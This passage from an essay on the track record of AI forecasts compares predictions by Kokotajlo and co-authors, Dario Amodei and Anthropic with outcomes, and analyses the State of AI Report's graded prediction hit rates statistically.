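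During 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast dates later, partly because progress was behind the scenario. By November 2026, they thought the revised dates were too late. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The new estimate is uncertain. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times rather than 1.7.

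### What company leaders promised

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. The delay was therefore at most 12 months, but a wait of 18 months is three times the forecast. That ratio gives a log error of +1.10, nearly as large as the error so far in Simon's 20-year prediction. A 12-month delay matters little to somebody planning for the next decade, but it would ruin a hiring plan for the next year.

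In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. That October, he said the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. His forecast was at most about a month too early if he meant only those companies. If he meant all code worldwide, it was clearly too early, and nobody has measured when, or whether, the share passed 90%. The share of lines written by AI also overstates its contribution when people still decide what to build and check the result.

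Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is not yet due. In 2025, the company said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6% and criticized the forecast as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. Without intermediate predictions, nobody can calculate the pace of progress relative to the forecast, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for their scenario. A grader will also have to decide whether proving famous theorems makes up for weakness at ordinary tasks.

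### Why a hit rate does not show direction

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the year before. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

These figures don't show whether the forecasters expected AI too soon, too late or neither, because the predictions came without probabilities. If the forecasters privately gave each one a 50% chance, 33 hits is almost exactly what they should have expected. If they gave each one 60%, they should have expected 41, and 33 would be weak evidence of overconfidence (z = −2.1). Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit would remove most of that shortfall (z = −0.5).

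As with Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, an event that happens much sooner than expected counts as a correct prediction, so the misses tend to look like excessive optimism. The forecasters attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

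At least one missed forecast was too slow, because the authors predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade and it did not. Misses were most common on subjects that have little to do with AI's abilities. Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partly right answers, the success rate was 63% for research but 38% each for investment and geopolitics. To tell whether the errors lean in one direction, a grader would have to mark each prediction as expecting more or less progress, record when each event happened, and ask the authors how confident they had been.
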